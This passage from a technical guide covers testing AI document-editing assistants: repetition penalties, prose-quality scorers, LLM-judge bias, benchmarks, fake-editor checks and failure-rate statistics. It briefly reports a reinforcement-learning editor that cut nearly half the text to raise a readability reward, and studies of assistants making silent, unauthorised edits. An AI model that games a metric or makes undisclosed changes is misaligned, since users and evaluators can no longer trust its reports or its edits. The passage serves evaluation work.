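| Length of match | Penalty | New probability |
|---|---|---|
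| 2 tokens | 0.80 | 97.8% |
| 4 tokens | 2.45 | 89.5% |
| 5 tokens | 4.29 | 57.6% |
| 6 tokens | 7.50 | 5.2% |
| 7 tokens | 13.13 | 0.02% |

DRY also has *sequence breakers*, which by default are line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. A match cannot extend across a breaker, and breakers themselves never receive a penalty. This lets the model reuse a speaker's name or start another bullet point.

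Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, tested the DRY method on 16,566 outputs from three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They measured how often the model's next token extended a match of at least four tokens with earlier text. DRY cut this from 12.4% of tokens to 6.5%. Random penalties applied equally often left the rate almost unchanged at 12.1%, so the improvement came from targeting matches. DRY also cut the rate by about half on two larger models, with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

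However, the measure behind the 47% figure also counts harmless repeats, such as the second use of a long company name, so the figure is not a reduction in loops alone. The outputs were no longer than 256 tokens, less than a page, so the study is of little use for testing repetition across a report.

The researchers also ran a human study with 600 pairs of outputs from Qwen 2.5-7B. Three people judged each pair without knowing which method had produced which text. On avoiding loops, they preferred DRY in 48% of comparisons and no intervention in 7%, and saw no difference in 45%. They rated DRY and no intervention about equal in fluency and formatting. When DRY was compared with an older penalty on repeated tokens, they preferred DRY's formatting in 64% of comparisons and the older penalty's in 8%. Some judges remarked that the older penalty had broken bulleted lists.

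### The blind spot

Chen and Wang found that the breakers also prevent the penalty from ending some loops. Suppose a model keeps repeating a line with six tokens between line breaks. Because a match can't cross a line break, it never gets longer than five tokens, and the penalty never rises above 4.29. If the next token has a probability of 99.9%, the penalty reduces it only to about 93%. That is still above the top-p threshold of 90%, so top-p sampling excludes every other token and the loop continues.

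To test this, they inserted colons into repeated sentences at different intervals and checked which loops DRY could stop. With six tokens between colons, 61% of the loops continued. With eight, only one of 415 did. When six models wrote freely, all 199 loops that DRY failed to stop had no more than seven tokens between breakers. A report's prose would rarely have breakers that close together, but a table, a list of short answers or a page of dialogue might.

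Chen and Wang count copies as well as measuring the length of the match. Their *count term* checks whether the last 24 tokens, including breakers, have appeared before and how many times the same token followed them. It starts after two such occurrences, and each further one triples the penalty. They tried adding it to DRY and using it to replace DRY's penalty on long matches. The first two columns of results cover 1,800 structured outputs from five models. The last column covers 320 attempts by two of those models to repeat a given text word for word.

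| Method | Outputs with a loop | Loops that reached the length limit | Exact copies when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's normal settings | 348 | 319 | 246 of 320 |
| DRY | 167 | 150 | 46 of 320 |
| DRY with count term | 34 | 0 | 28 of 320 |
| Count term alone | 92 | 1 | 138 of 320 |

### When text has to repeat

A method that prevents repetition can also prevent correct copying, as the last column shows. DRY can't distinguish an unwanted loop from a sentence the user asked for five times, because both repeat earlier text. Weidmann and colleagues report that DRY also reduced repeated sequences on prompts that asked for exact copies, but their measure doesn't separate loops that DRY stopped from copies that it spoiled.

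In one set of Chen and Wang's tasks, the models had to copy a note of more than 25 tokens into every record of a table or data file. At their normal settings, Qwen3-4B got an average of 38% of records right and Llama-3.1-8B got 25%. With the DRY repetition penalty, neither got any right. The models added extra spaces to later copies of the note, which broke the match and so avoided the penalty. A tester who ignores differences in spacing would miss these changes.

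DRY can also damage text that nobody thinks of as a copy. It lowered accuracy on two sets of maths problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, partly because a solution has to reuse its own expressions. On one problem, Qwen3-4B worked out the correct answer, (a + 5)(b + 2), and then gave its final answer as (a + 5)(a + 2). Similar errors could occur in a contract, which has to repeat defined terms, clause references and account numbers exactly.

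Weidmann and colleagues found no such loss on a 70-billion-parameter model, which solved 92.1% of one set of problems without DRY and 92.0% with it. They used a larger model and let DRY look back 1,024 tokens instead of 4,096. When Chen and Wang tried the 1,024-token limit on harder problems, Qwen3-4B recovered 5 points but was still 9.2 points worse than without DRY.

Neither team tested document editing, but DRY seems likely to work particularly badly when a model regenerates a document. Almost all of the output should match the original, which is in the model's context, so DRY would keep penalising correct text. Anyone editing documents with an open model should turn such penalties off or make targeted edits, and testers should record the penalty settings with the others.

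Training a model not to repeat itself has risks too. *One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, November 2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model converted to read text one byte at a time. Repeated 8-grams appeared in 46% of its answers, compared with 6% of a commercial model's answers to the same questions. Training the converted model to prefer its cleaner answers cut the share of bad samples from 11.9% to 7.7%, but its score on 300 maths problems fell from 97.7% to 80.7%.

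An extra round of training on short, correct answers brought the maths score back to 92.7%. A later attempt reduced bad samples to 0.2%, mostly because the model had almost stopped reasoning before it answered. A tester should therefore try any repetition fix on tasks unrelated to repetition, and on at least one that requires exact copying.

### Fixing repeated passages and restated points

DRY and the count term act on exact sequences of tokens, so they don't stop a model from restating a point in new words. They also suit loops better than repeated passages, because the penalty may break up the second copy of a section without removing it. This could leave a reworded duplicate, which is harder to find than an exact copy.

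A repeated passage is easier to fix right after the edit that created it. The harness can count extra copies each time the assistant changes the file and show the user both locations. It can also give the assistant a single command for moving a passage, so the assistant doesn't have to insert and delete it in separate steps.

To avoid restating points, the assistant needs to know what the rest of the document contains. A user can give it a list of the main points and the section where each belongs, and ask it to refer to a point made elsewhere instead of explaining it again. The list should also mark deliberate repeats.

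In either case, the assistant should report suspected duplicates before deleting anything. Two contract clauses may differ by one word that the parties negotiated, and the copy in chapter 6 may be the one the author later corrected.

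## Judging whether the prose got better or worse

An assistant can make the requested change, keep the meaning, repeat nothing and still return a document that is tiresome to read. Asking people to point to faults is more useful than asking whether the document is "well written", because the faults show what to fix.

| Fault | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | "It is worth noting that repairs were, in many respects, a key area of focus" | The only content is that the survey covered repairs |
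| Vagueness | "Various factors affected waiting times", where the original named a shortage of plumbers | The reader no longer learns the cause |
| Stock phrase | "a sense of unease", "hung in the air" | The reader has seen it many times before |
| Repeated sentence pattern | "a mix of desperation and resolve", then "a mix of relief and gratitude" | The second phrase sounds like a copy of the first |
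| Lost transition | "Repairs took longer. Satisfaction rose", without the original's "even so" | The reader can't tell that the result was surprising |
| Shifting voice | Nine plain paragraphs, then "This underscores the pivotal role of tenant engagement" | One paragraph seems to have a different author |

The stock phrases and the repeated pattern come from *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Philippe Laban and Chien-Sheng Wu. In the study, eighteen professionals trained in creative writing edited 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-70B. One writer shortened a description of an expressway from "a concrete behemoth that cast long shadows over the desolate landscape" to "cast a long shadow".

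The writers made 8,035 edits and sorted them into seven categories. The most common were awkward wording (28%), poor sentence structure (20%), unnecessary explanation (18%) and clichés (17%). The proportions were similar for all three models.

When three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, one made 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others 6.0 and 6.3. All three objected to a line about numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle", but two labelled it a cliché and the third unnecessary explanation. A tester should therefore not rely too much on the label a reader gives a fault.

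A human original has faults too, so the tester should have readers mark the faults in both versions, then list which ones the edit removed and which it added. Comparing only the total number of faults would show no change if an edit fixed five clumsy sentences and introduced five stock phrases.

### What readers agree on

Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, studied how far readers agree about such faults. They asked 19 experts in fields such as writing, journalism and linguistics to define "slop", a popular word for poor AI-generated text, and grouped the answers into seven faults: low information density, irrelevance, factual errors, bias, poor structure, incoherence and unsuitable tone.

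Three professional copy-editors then read news articles, some of them written by people, and short AI answers to search queries. They first decided whether each text was slop, then marked the faulty passages. All three read the same 45 articles and 10 answers so that the researchers could compare their judgements.

Between 64% and 80% of the passages one editor marked overlapped with passages another editor marked. But the editors agreed on whether a text was slop overall only about as often as chance would predict, with kappa between −0.12 and 0.11. A second agreement statistic, which depends less on how common each answer is, was also low, at 0.07 to 0.21.

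The overlap figures don't correct for the overlap that occurs by chance when editors mark a lot of text. Even so, texts with more marked passages were more likely to be labelled slop (a correlation of 0.63), so counting faults seems to measure something that bothers readers.

Which faults mattered most depended on the kind of text, so testers should adapt their list of faults to the document. In news articles, the most important faults included irrelevance, thin content and unsuitable tone. For instance, all three editors objected to a digression about Roman physicians treating gladiators. In the short answers, factual errors and poor structure mattered more.

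Software did poorly at the same task. The best simple classifier used only features of sentence structure. Given one text labelled as slop and one without the label, it would correctly identify the slop about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Using the same guide, GPT-5 called 8% of texts slop and the editors called 34% slop. When asked about one fault at a time, GPT-5 marked 374 passages to the editors' 135, but its passages covered only about 3% of the text the editors had marked. It flagged 80% of the articles, and the editors had marked faults in 81% of those. This is no better than flagging articles at random, because the editors had marked faults in 82% of all the articles.

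### A scorer trained on editors' changes

If judging prose directly is hard, a scorer might learn from professional editors' changes. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used 1,282 AI paragraphs paired with their edited versions, with both versions scored for quality from 1 to 10. They trained a small model on 1,000 of these pairs to predict the scores and pick the better paragraph.

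They then tested it on 4,729 human judgements of which of two texts was better written. The judgements came from five collections, and experts made those in four of them. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each scorer agreed with the human choice. Guessing would score 50%.

| Scorer | Human against AI text | Edited AI paragraphs | Two human writers | Average of all five collections |
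|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained scorer | 99.8 | 72.6 | 67.3 | 74.3 |
| Pangram, an AI detector | 100.0 | 56.5 | 47.3 | 65.0 |
| o3 | 67.7 | 41.4 | 67.5 | 64.3 |
| o1 | 25.8 | 39.8 | 68.7 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 37.8 | 47.7 | 40.9 |

Much of the trained scorer's lead comes from the collection in the first column. The human text there was always the better one, so an AI detector gets a perfect score without judging quality. Excluding that collection, the trained scorer averages 68% and o3 averages 63%.

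The second column is the most relevant to editing. All three OpenAI models scored below 50%, so they usually picked the paragraph the experts had ranked lower. The trained scorer did much better, although its training data came from the same collection.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested the scorer on new work. They generated 20 revisions of each of 100 AI drafts and discarded any that scored below the draft. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a randomly chosen revision and the highest-scoring revision. On average, the draft ranked 2.26, the random revision 2.09 and the highest-scoring revision 1.58, where 1 is best. Editing alone helped only slightly, and most of the improvement came from choosing the highest-scoring revision.

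Small differences in score barely predicted which version a writer would prefer. When two versions were within half a point of each other, a writer preferred the higher-scoring one 55% of the time, compared with 80% when the gap was more than three points. In a separate test, each expert edit raised the median score by only about 0.2 points, so a scorer like this can't reliably show whether one small edit helped. It was also trained on paragraphs of 150 to 400 words, so it is poorly suited to finding a lost transition between chapters.

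### LLM judges and AI prose

GPT-4o's 7.5% means it preferred the AI text to the human text in more than nine out of ten pairs. Chakrabarty and colleagues also show a model preferring its own paragraph, which it labelled "more streamlined", to one by Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature.

This bias is a particular problem when testing editors, because the original is usually a person's writing and the edited version is partly an AI's. The judge's errors will tend to favour the edit, so testing more documents won't cancel them out.

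The bias may be weaker in later models, since o3 preferred the human text in 68% of the pairs. But it still wrongly preferred the AI text in almost a third of them.

LLM judges may also reward some of the faults testers are looking for. Shaib and colleagues cite research which found that reward models, which score outputs to train other models, give too much weight to length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A judge could prefer an edit only because it pads a paragraph and adds bullet points.

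A tester who uses an LLM judge should choose one from a different developer than the assistant's and run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the texts the second time. If the judge picks a different text the second time, the result should count as a tie. Swapping the order deals with a bias towards the first or second text but not a bias towards AI prose, so people should have the final say on quality.

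### What long-writing benchmarks score

Several benchmarks test long writing, but most require new text. *LongWeave* (Xiao, Huang et al., 2025) tests 23 models on seven tasks with outputs of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The models write biographies from lists of facts, sales reports from tables, and news articles in the Associated Press's house style. They also repair code, put shuffled paragraphs in order, build a dictionary of keys and values, and simulate a simple machine step by step.

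LongWeave mostly checks whether the output contains the right facts and follows the rules. For news articles, it takes the harmonic mean of the scores for fact coverage and style, which is low if either score is low. An article with 90% of the facts and a style score of 10% would get 18%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50%.

The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 54.56% overall. LongWriter-glm4-9B, a model built for long outputs, scored 22% overall, with 67% on biographies but only 4% on simulating the machine. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to prose quality. None of the tasks involves revising prose, although repairing code and reordering paragraphs do start from existing material.

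WritingBench comes closer to judging quality. It has 1,200 writing requests, each with its own five criteria, and a small model trained on 50,000 human-labelled examples scores the answers from 1 to 10. *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses it to test a model trained for long writing. The paper also uses its own benchmark, Arena-Write, in which a judge compares the model's answers to 100 requests with those of six other models. Arena-Write reports the results as Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

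| Model | WritingBench | Arena-Write |
|---|---|---|
| LongWriter-Zero | 8.69 | 1447 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.68 | 1343 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.60 | 1185 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.55 | 1343 |
| GPT-4o | 8.16 | 947 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.95 | 1236 |

The benchmarks give conflicting results for some of these models. LongWriter-Zero and Claude Sonnet 4 are only 0.09 points apart on WritingBench, but their Arena-Write ratings imply, by the usual Elo formula, that LongWriter-Zero would win about 82% of direct comparisons. DeepSeek-V3 scored well below Claude Sonnet 4 on WritingBench but above it on Arena-Write.

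The scorers may also be biased towards LongWriter-Zero's writing. LongWriter-Zero comes from the Qwen2.5 family, as do the model that scored its writing during training, WritingBench's scorer and Arena-Write's judge. Wu and colleagues recognised this risk and added comparisons judged by GPT-4.1 and by people. The human judges still preferred LongWriter-Zero but called more ties, which lowered its win rate.

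All these models are now old, and high benchmark scores don't guarantee good work from current ones. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real work tasks from Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that lead its index of benchmark results. An earlier round in October used 11 tasks, which included drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score in that round, 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

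Testers can still borrow WritingBench's idea of using separate criteria for each request. For the housing report, the criteria might be that the first page gives the main finding, that a tenant could follow every chapter, and that each recommendation names who should act on it. Testers should write the criteria before seeing the edited version.

### Evidence from revision

2026 studies of revision suggest some ways an overall score can mislead. *APRES* (2026) describes a system that uses o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to revise scientific papers through find-and-replace edits, which let the researchers track each change and stop the system from altering experimental results. The revised papers had higher predicted quality, but the system was trying to raise that prediction, so independent readers might not see the same improvement.

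*LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) compares drafts of research reports with versions after one, two and three rounds of AI editing. Editing corrected a table in one report, changing a study's setting from "Arab Region" to "Jordan" and its participants from 3,348 to 280 students and 50 faculty. In another report, editing made the attribution of claims worse. The paper warns that a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the editing added the information that earned it.

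This is one of the few tests of repeated editing, but it scores research reports as a whole, not just their prose. The editor in the three-round sequence also received source extracts and instructions to check facts, so the results can't isolate the effect of extra rounds.

Editing may also improve some parts of a document and make others worse. Da Silva and colleagues found that people revising abstracts improved weak writing, especially by replacing text, but tended to make the strongest writing worse. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since passages picked for an unusually high score will often score lower the second time. The finding is still a good reason to test an assistant on good passages as well as bad ones.

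Human editors often look for particular problems and fix those, but AI revision may not focus on weak spots. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 changed 13% to 29% of the words in literary translations, depending on the language pair. Its edits were spread across the whole text. It was no more likely to change words that had been uncertain choices in the first draft than confident ones, although uncertain wording isn't always bad wording.

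### When polish removes meaning

Deleting the difficult parts may be the easiest way to make a text more readable. *RLDE* (Parkar, Marimuthu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an editor trained by reinforcement learning. At each sentence, the editor can do nothing, insert text, or delete or replace up to five tokens. It receives a reward if the paragraph becomes easier to read, more predictable in its wording or more grammatical, and a penalty if the meaning changes too much or the text becomes too short.

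The researchers then trained a version without the penalty for lost meaning:

| Result | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length, compared with the original | 97% | 55% |
| Similarity in meaning to the original | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Gain in readability score | 10.1 | 14.2 |
| Successful corrections | 56.2% | 18.5% |

A tester who measured only readability would have chosen the editor that cut nearly half the text. The readability score, Flesch Reading Ease, depends only on the length of sentences and words:

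*Reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × words per sentence − 84.6 × syllables per word*

"Tenants must report leaks at once unless the leak is outside the building" scores 76.5 on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, where higher scores mean easier text. Deleting everything after "once" raises the score to 87.9, but tenants now have to report every leak.

The penalties don't rule out such edits. The length penalty applies only when a paragraph shrinks below 80% of its previous length, and the penalty for lost meaning applies only when similarity falls below 0.85. A long paragraph could lose its one exception without triggering either penalty, so the tester still needs the list of commitments.

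Three language specialists also rated edits to 200 paragraphs without knowing which system had made them. They gave a 2023 version of GPT-4 4.6 out of 5 for overall quality and RLDE 4.4. But they judged 22.1% of GPT-4's edits unnecessary, compared with 12.4% of RLDE's, and scored GPT-4 lower for preserving meaning (4.5 against 4.9). GPT-4 would therefore have ranked first on quality alone, even though the user would probably want to undo more of its edits. The essays averaged only 245 tokens, so the difference could be larger or smaller in a long document.

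Human edits that improve prose can also change its meaning. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, about 30% of the writers' edits, excluding deletions, did so. That was fine for fiction, but a scorer trained on such edits may learn to reward changes that would be unacceptable in a contract.

### Comparing an edited document with the original

The best test of the prose is a blind comparison by people who know the genre. Lawyers should judge a contract, and people who read or write housing reports should judge the housing report. Three readers per passage are enough to settle most disagreements by majority. For a broad request such as "make this report clearer", the test could work like this:

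1. Before running the assistant, pick four passages at random from each third of the document. Each should have 150 to 400 words.
2. Run the assistant and find the same passages in the edited version. Include the paragraphs before and after each one, so that readers can judge the transitions.
3. Remove tracked changes and anything else that reveals which version is which, and show the two versions in random order.
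4. Ask each reader which version suits its purpose better, or whether there is no difference. Then ask them to mark the faults in both.
5. Give the whole original to one new group of readers and the whole edited version to another. Ask both groups to rate the document and mark any place where the writer seems to change.

The samples should come from the start, middle and end of the document because an assistant may edit some parts more than others. Karpo and Chernodub found that models left more sentences untouched as the input grew, so an assistant might polish the introduction and barely touch the last chapter. The tester should report results for each third as well as the total. If the request named only one passage, the readers should compare the original and edited versions of that passage and its surroundings, and step 5 still applies.

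The edited passages and the whole document need separate scores because an edit can improve one and harm the other. Suppose an assistant rewrites chapter 3 of the housing report in a lively style. Readers who see only that chapter may prefer the new version, while those who read the whole report find that it no longer matches the rest. If readers of the edited report often mark a change of writer at the start or end of chapter 3, and readers of the original don't, the edit probably changed the voice.

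With 12 passages, small differences could easily be due to chance. If most readers prefer the original in 7 passages and the edited version in 5, the tester has learned very little. A split of 10 to 2 or wider, in either direction, would happen only about 4% of the time if the versions were equally good.

The tester should also decide in advance what share of passages the assistant may make worse. *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English-Swedish Medical Question Answering* (2026) set this limit at 10% and used Claude Opus 5.5 to compare 200 translated exam questions before and after editing. Edits written by models were better 4.3 times as often as they were worse. But given the sample size, the share made worse could have been as high as 17.1%, so the researchers rejected the models' edits and kept only those made by ordinary code.

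For a long sequence of edits, readers should compare the original with the versions after, say, 1, 5, 10 and 20 edits. Each comparison needs new readers, because people who have already read the report will find it easier to follow the second time. The tester should also count stock phrases and formulaic closing sentences in every version to see whether they are increasing.

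## Checking the scorers and deciding whether an assistant passes

Programs, LLM judges and human readers can all score an edit wrongly. A program may treat an empty reply as an edit that damaged nothing, and a judge may report damage in a sentence that nobody changed. Before using a scorer on an assistant, testers should try it on outputs whose correct scores they already know.

### Fake editors

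A *fake editor* is a short program that treats every document in the same crude way, so the tester can work out its correct scores by hand. The table lists these scores for the housing report, in which the number of tenants interviewed changes from 2,200 to 800.

| What the fake editor does | Local edit success | Edit-ripple adherence | Protected sentences damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the report unchanged | 0/5 | 0/15 | 0/380 |
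| Returns nothing | 0/5 | 0/15 | 380/380 |
| Returns the first half, unchanged | 0/5 | 0/15 | About 190/380 |
| Replaces "2,200" everywhere | 5/5 | 0/15 | 1/380 (the 2021 survey) |
| Returns a correct edit prepared by hand | 5/5 | 15/15 | 0/380 |
| Returns the correct edit with one protected sentence altered | 5/5 | 15/15 | 1/380 |

If the scorer's figures differ from these, the scorer is wrong. For example, a scorer that checks only sentences it can match to the original will find no damage in an empty reply. The set needs a correct edit because otherwise a scorer that failed every output would look reliable.

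*EditPropBench* set limits in advance on how well its fake editors should score. Some of these editors returned the manuscript unchanged, returned nothing or cut off the end. Others updated only some of the dependent sentences, or added hedges without changing any facts. Most scored within the limits. A program that replaced the old number only in the target sentences scored 0.04 on edit-ripple adherence, while one that replaced it throughout scored 0.75. A tester should run both, because the difference shows how much of the score an assistant could get by finding and replacing the old number.

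On the main set of manuscripts, the results were indeterminate for the program that cut off the end and for one of those that updated only some of the dependent sentences. Their limits applied to a score meant to catch manuscripts that contain the requested change but contradict it elsewhere. This score is the difference between local edit success and overall consistency, multiplied by a weight. The weight is 0.98 if the editor updated 90% of the target sentences, 0.5 at 70% and 0.02 at 50%. Both programs updated too few target sentences for the score to be informative.

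If the result is indeterminate, this score cannot show whether an editor could gain by cutting off the end of the document. The tester cannot count the result as a pass and needs another check, such as the share of the original sentences still present.

The LLM judge reported damage in text identical to the original when it scored the program that returned everything unchanged. *EditPropBench* raised the permitted damage rate from 0.05 to 0.10 before release because of one such false alarm. The judge's average damage rate for unchanged text was only 0.007, but at that rate it would report two or three damaged sentences in an untouched housing report. It would be better to fix the scorer than to loosen the limit, by having a program pass identical sentences automatically and send only the changed ones to the judge.

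### Comparing scorers with people and with each other

Zhu and colleagues had three experienced developers compare 100 pairs of working code repairs without knowing which models had written them. Ranking the repairs by excess edit distance matched the majority's choice in 96.9% of decided pairs for faithfulness to the original and 94.8% for ease of review. These figures exclude pairs the majority called a tie, so they may overstate how well the score works in close cases.

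In a separate audit, one person read 100 working repairs with a large excess. The reader found unnecessary edits in 79, judged 17 to be valid alternative fixes and could not decide about four. Excluding those four, 82.3% of the repairs clearly contained unnecessary edits.

The score is therefore better for ranking two edits than for showing that one edit went too far. A test that failed every output with a large excess would wrongly fail about one in six of those outputs. That share could be higher in prose, which usually allows more good alternatives. A tester can use excess edit distance to compare assistants and choose outputs to read, but shouldn't fail an output on that score alone.

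General similarity scores did much worse in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, which compared eight of them with its parser-based scores on 9,851 outputs. The paper focused on about 4,600 outputs within 20% of the original's length, since any method can tell that half a document is missing. On these, the best alternative, GPT-5.4 acting as a judge, explained only about 22% of the variation in the parser-based scores, compared with about 40% on all the outputs.

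Scores that compared wording penalised harmless changes too heavily, while embeddings and LLM judges scored damaged documents too highly when they still looked much like the original. This is another reason to ask a judge about one commitment at a time, such as whether the buyer still has 30 days to pay, instead of asking how similar two contracts are.

The parsers were also imperfect, so Laban and colleagues inspected very low scores to see whether the model had failed or the parser had rejected an acceptable answer. They then fixed the parsers and repeated the tests. They also looked for tasks on which both trial models scored below 80%, because the fault could lie in the instruction or the scorer. A tester can check the instruction and scorer in the same way for any item that every assistant fails. The tester also needs to read some high-scoring outputs, because checking only low scores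 would miss scorers that are too lenient.

LLM judges seem more reliable at yes-or-no questions than at grading severity. *EditPropBench* gave three judges 60 revisions of protected sentences with known answers. In 90–95% of cases, the judges were right about whether there was damage, but they chose the correct grade, such as harmless rewording or minor damage, in only 70–80%. People should therefore grade the severity of any change that could decide the result.

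Agreement between judges can also depend on the kind of change. When Zhu and colleagues had five models label 500 code repairs, the models agreed closely on whether a repair added features (kappa 0.90), but much less on whether it changed the program's behaviour (kappa 0.40). The second question is usually more important to a user. Judges that agree closely can still be wrong, because they may share a bias, such as a preference for AI prose.

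Before the main test, two people should independently label about 100 changes, including plenty of serious ones. The tester can then calculate what share of the serious changes each scorer finds, and what share of the changes it flags are serious. Overall accuracy can mislead, because if only five of 100 changes are serious, a scorer that flags nothing is 95% accurate.

A small sample also makes the measured agreement between a judge and a person uncertain. In *EditPropBench*, the main judge agreed well with an independent person on whether hard sentences had been updated (kappa 0.87), but the comparison covered only 30 sentences, and the true kappa could plausibly be as low as 0.68.

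### How much a clean result proves

Suppose an assistant makes no serious errors in 60 independent runs. If its true failure rate were 5%, the chance of such a result would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. By the usual 95% standard, the result therefore leaves open a failure rate of up to about 5%. A useful approximation is:

*Highest plausible failure rate after no failures = 3 ÷ number of independent runs*

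Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 clean runs, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

Five runs on one document don't count as five independent tests, because the same awkward clause may cause the same error every time. Suppose a tester makes 15 runs on each of 24 documents, and the assistant fails every run on two documents and none on the others. That is 30 failures in 360 runs, or 8.3%. If the runs were independent, the plausible range for the failure rate would be about 5% to 11%. But all the failures came from two of the 24 documents, and the plausible range for the share of documents that cause failures is 1% to 27%.

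Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how large this effect can be, using a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error, the usual measure of chance variation in an average, was 0.44 points when the questions were treated as independent and 1.34 points when they were grouped by passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40–60% too small.

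Repeated runs are still useful for finding errors that appear only some of the time. If an assistant makes a particular error one time in five, five runs have a 67% chance of revealing it, compared with 20% for a single run. But repeated runs cannot replace a variety of questions. In one of Miller's examples, running every question four times halves the variance of the average score, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Doubling the number of questions also halves the variance, and adding more reduces it further.

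Miller advises against reducing a model's randomness setting just to get steadier scores, because this can change the behaviour under test. The tester should use the settings users will have.

### Missing outputs

Some runs produce nothing to score because the service fails, the model declines or the harness crashes. How a study counts these runs affects the rates it reports. AlShikh's study of silent overrides gives each Claude model's rate both for all 145 prompts and for complete cases only. The difference between the two rates implies that 11 outputs were missing for Claude Opus 5.5 and 25 for Claude Fable 5.2.

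| Model | Missing outputs counted as no override | Missing outputs left out | Missing outputs counted as overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62/145 = 42.8% | 62/134 = 46.3% | 73/145 = 50.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43/145 = 29.7% | 43/120 = 35.8% | 68/145 = 46.9% |

The last column is a worst case and probably too pessimistic, but it shows that the missing outputs leave more doubt about Fable 5.2 than about Opus 5.5. Ignoring them is safe only if they would resemble the rest, and they may not. For example, if an assistant tends to run out of time on long documents, the remaining outputs come mostly from short ones.

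A tester should decide before the test how to treat each cause of a missing output. They can reasonably repeat a run after a network failure and note that they did so. If the assistant declined the task, or stopped halfway because it reached its output limit, the user would not have received the edited document, so the run should count as a failure to complete the task. It should not count as an unauthorised edit if the original file is intact. The report should give the number of missing outputs for each assistant.

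### A test plan with 360 outputs

These checks fit into a test with 24 documents, three edit requests for each document and five runs of each request. A reasonable mix would be 16 synthetic documents and eight real ones, and they should match the lengths and kinds of document that people will submit. The tester should set aside a few other documents for trying out prompts and scorers, because adjusting these on the test documents would inflate the results.

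| Request | How to divide the 24 documents | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct spelling and grammar | 12 with planted errors, 12 with no errors | 120 |
| Change one fact | All with a list of required updates | 120 |
| Make a larger change | 12 requests to move a section, 12 to improve one | 120 |

Every run starts from a fresh copy of the original in a new conversation. The tester sets the pass marks and the labels before the first run.

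| Question | How to check it | Outputs checked |
|---|---|---|
| Is the document complete, and are other files intact? | Program | All |
| Did the assistant make the requested change and all required updates? | Program, then an LLM judge for wording the program doesn't recognise | All |
| Which protected sentences changed? | Diff | All |
| Did any commitment change? | Program for numbers, dates and words such as "must" and "not"; judge for the rest, with quotations | All |
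| Are there extra copies of a passage? | Program, plus a judge for points restated in new words | All |
| Are the headings, tables, footnotes and formatting intact? | Program | All |
| Did the reply disclose each unauthorised edit? | Judge compares the reply with the list of changes; a person confirms | Those with unauthorised edits |
| Did the prose improve? | Three readers compare the versions blind | One run for each of the 12 improved sections |

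A person should read every change that a scorer flags as possibly serious, and every case on which the program and the judge disagree. The person should also read the diffs for 60 randomly chosen outputs in which the scorers flagged nothing, spread across as many documents as possible. If none of these contains a serious change, probably no more than about 5% of all unflagged outputs do. The true limit may be somewhat higher because some of the 60 outputs come from the same document.

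The tester groups the results by document, calculating each document's failure rate over its 15 outputs and then averaging the 24 rates. A common way to find the plausible range is to draw 24 documents at random from the set, allowing repeats, average their rates, and repeat this several thousand times. The range is the one containing the middle 95% of the averages. *EditPropBench* used this kind of resampling on its 89 manuscripts because some of its 122 items shared a manuscript.

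This method doesn't work if the assistant had no failures, because every random draw also averages zero. The tester should then use the limit for 24 independent documents, which is about 12% even though all 360 outputs were right. Getting 360 outputs from 60 documents, with three requests per document and two runs per request, would lower the limit to about 5%. But it would require labelling another 36 documents, and two runs would miss more intermittent errors.

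The three requests also need separate results. An assistant may correct spelling safely but damage contracts when it moves a section, and an average over both would hide the damage. The 60 outputs for the error-free texts come from only 12 documents.

To compare two assistants, the tester should give both the same items and subtract their rates document by document. The same documents are often hard for both, and subtraction removes much of that shared variation. By Miller's formula, if the two assistants' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them this way halves the variance of the difference.

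It also helps to run one assistant twice and compare the two sets of results as if they came from different assistants. *evalci* (2026) points out that a model can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two models. If two different assistants differ by no more than the two runs of one assistant, the test has not shown a difference between them.

This plan covers single edits only. Long sequences need their own relays and checkpoints, and the tester should report those results separately.

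### Pass marks

It makes more sense to give each change a severity and set a limit for each level than to base the pass mark on the average number of changes. With an average, ten altered commas would count as ten times worse than one altered obligation in a contract, even though the obligation may be enough to reject an assistant and the commas may not be.

| Severity | Example in the supply contract | Possible limit |
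|---|---|---|
| Critical | "must replace faulty Goods" becomes "should replace faulty Goods" | None in any output |
| Serious | The schedule still gives the old delivery period, or a clause appears twice | No more than one document in 24 |
| Minor | A comma moves without affecting the meaning | No fixed limit, but report the number |

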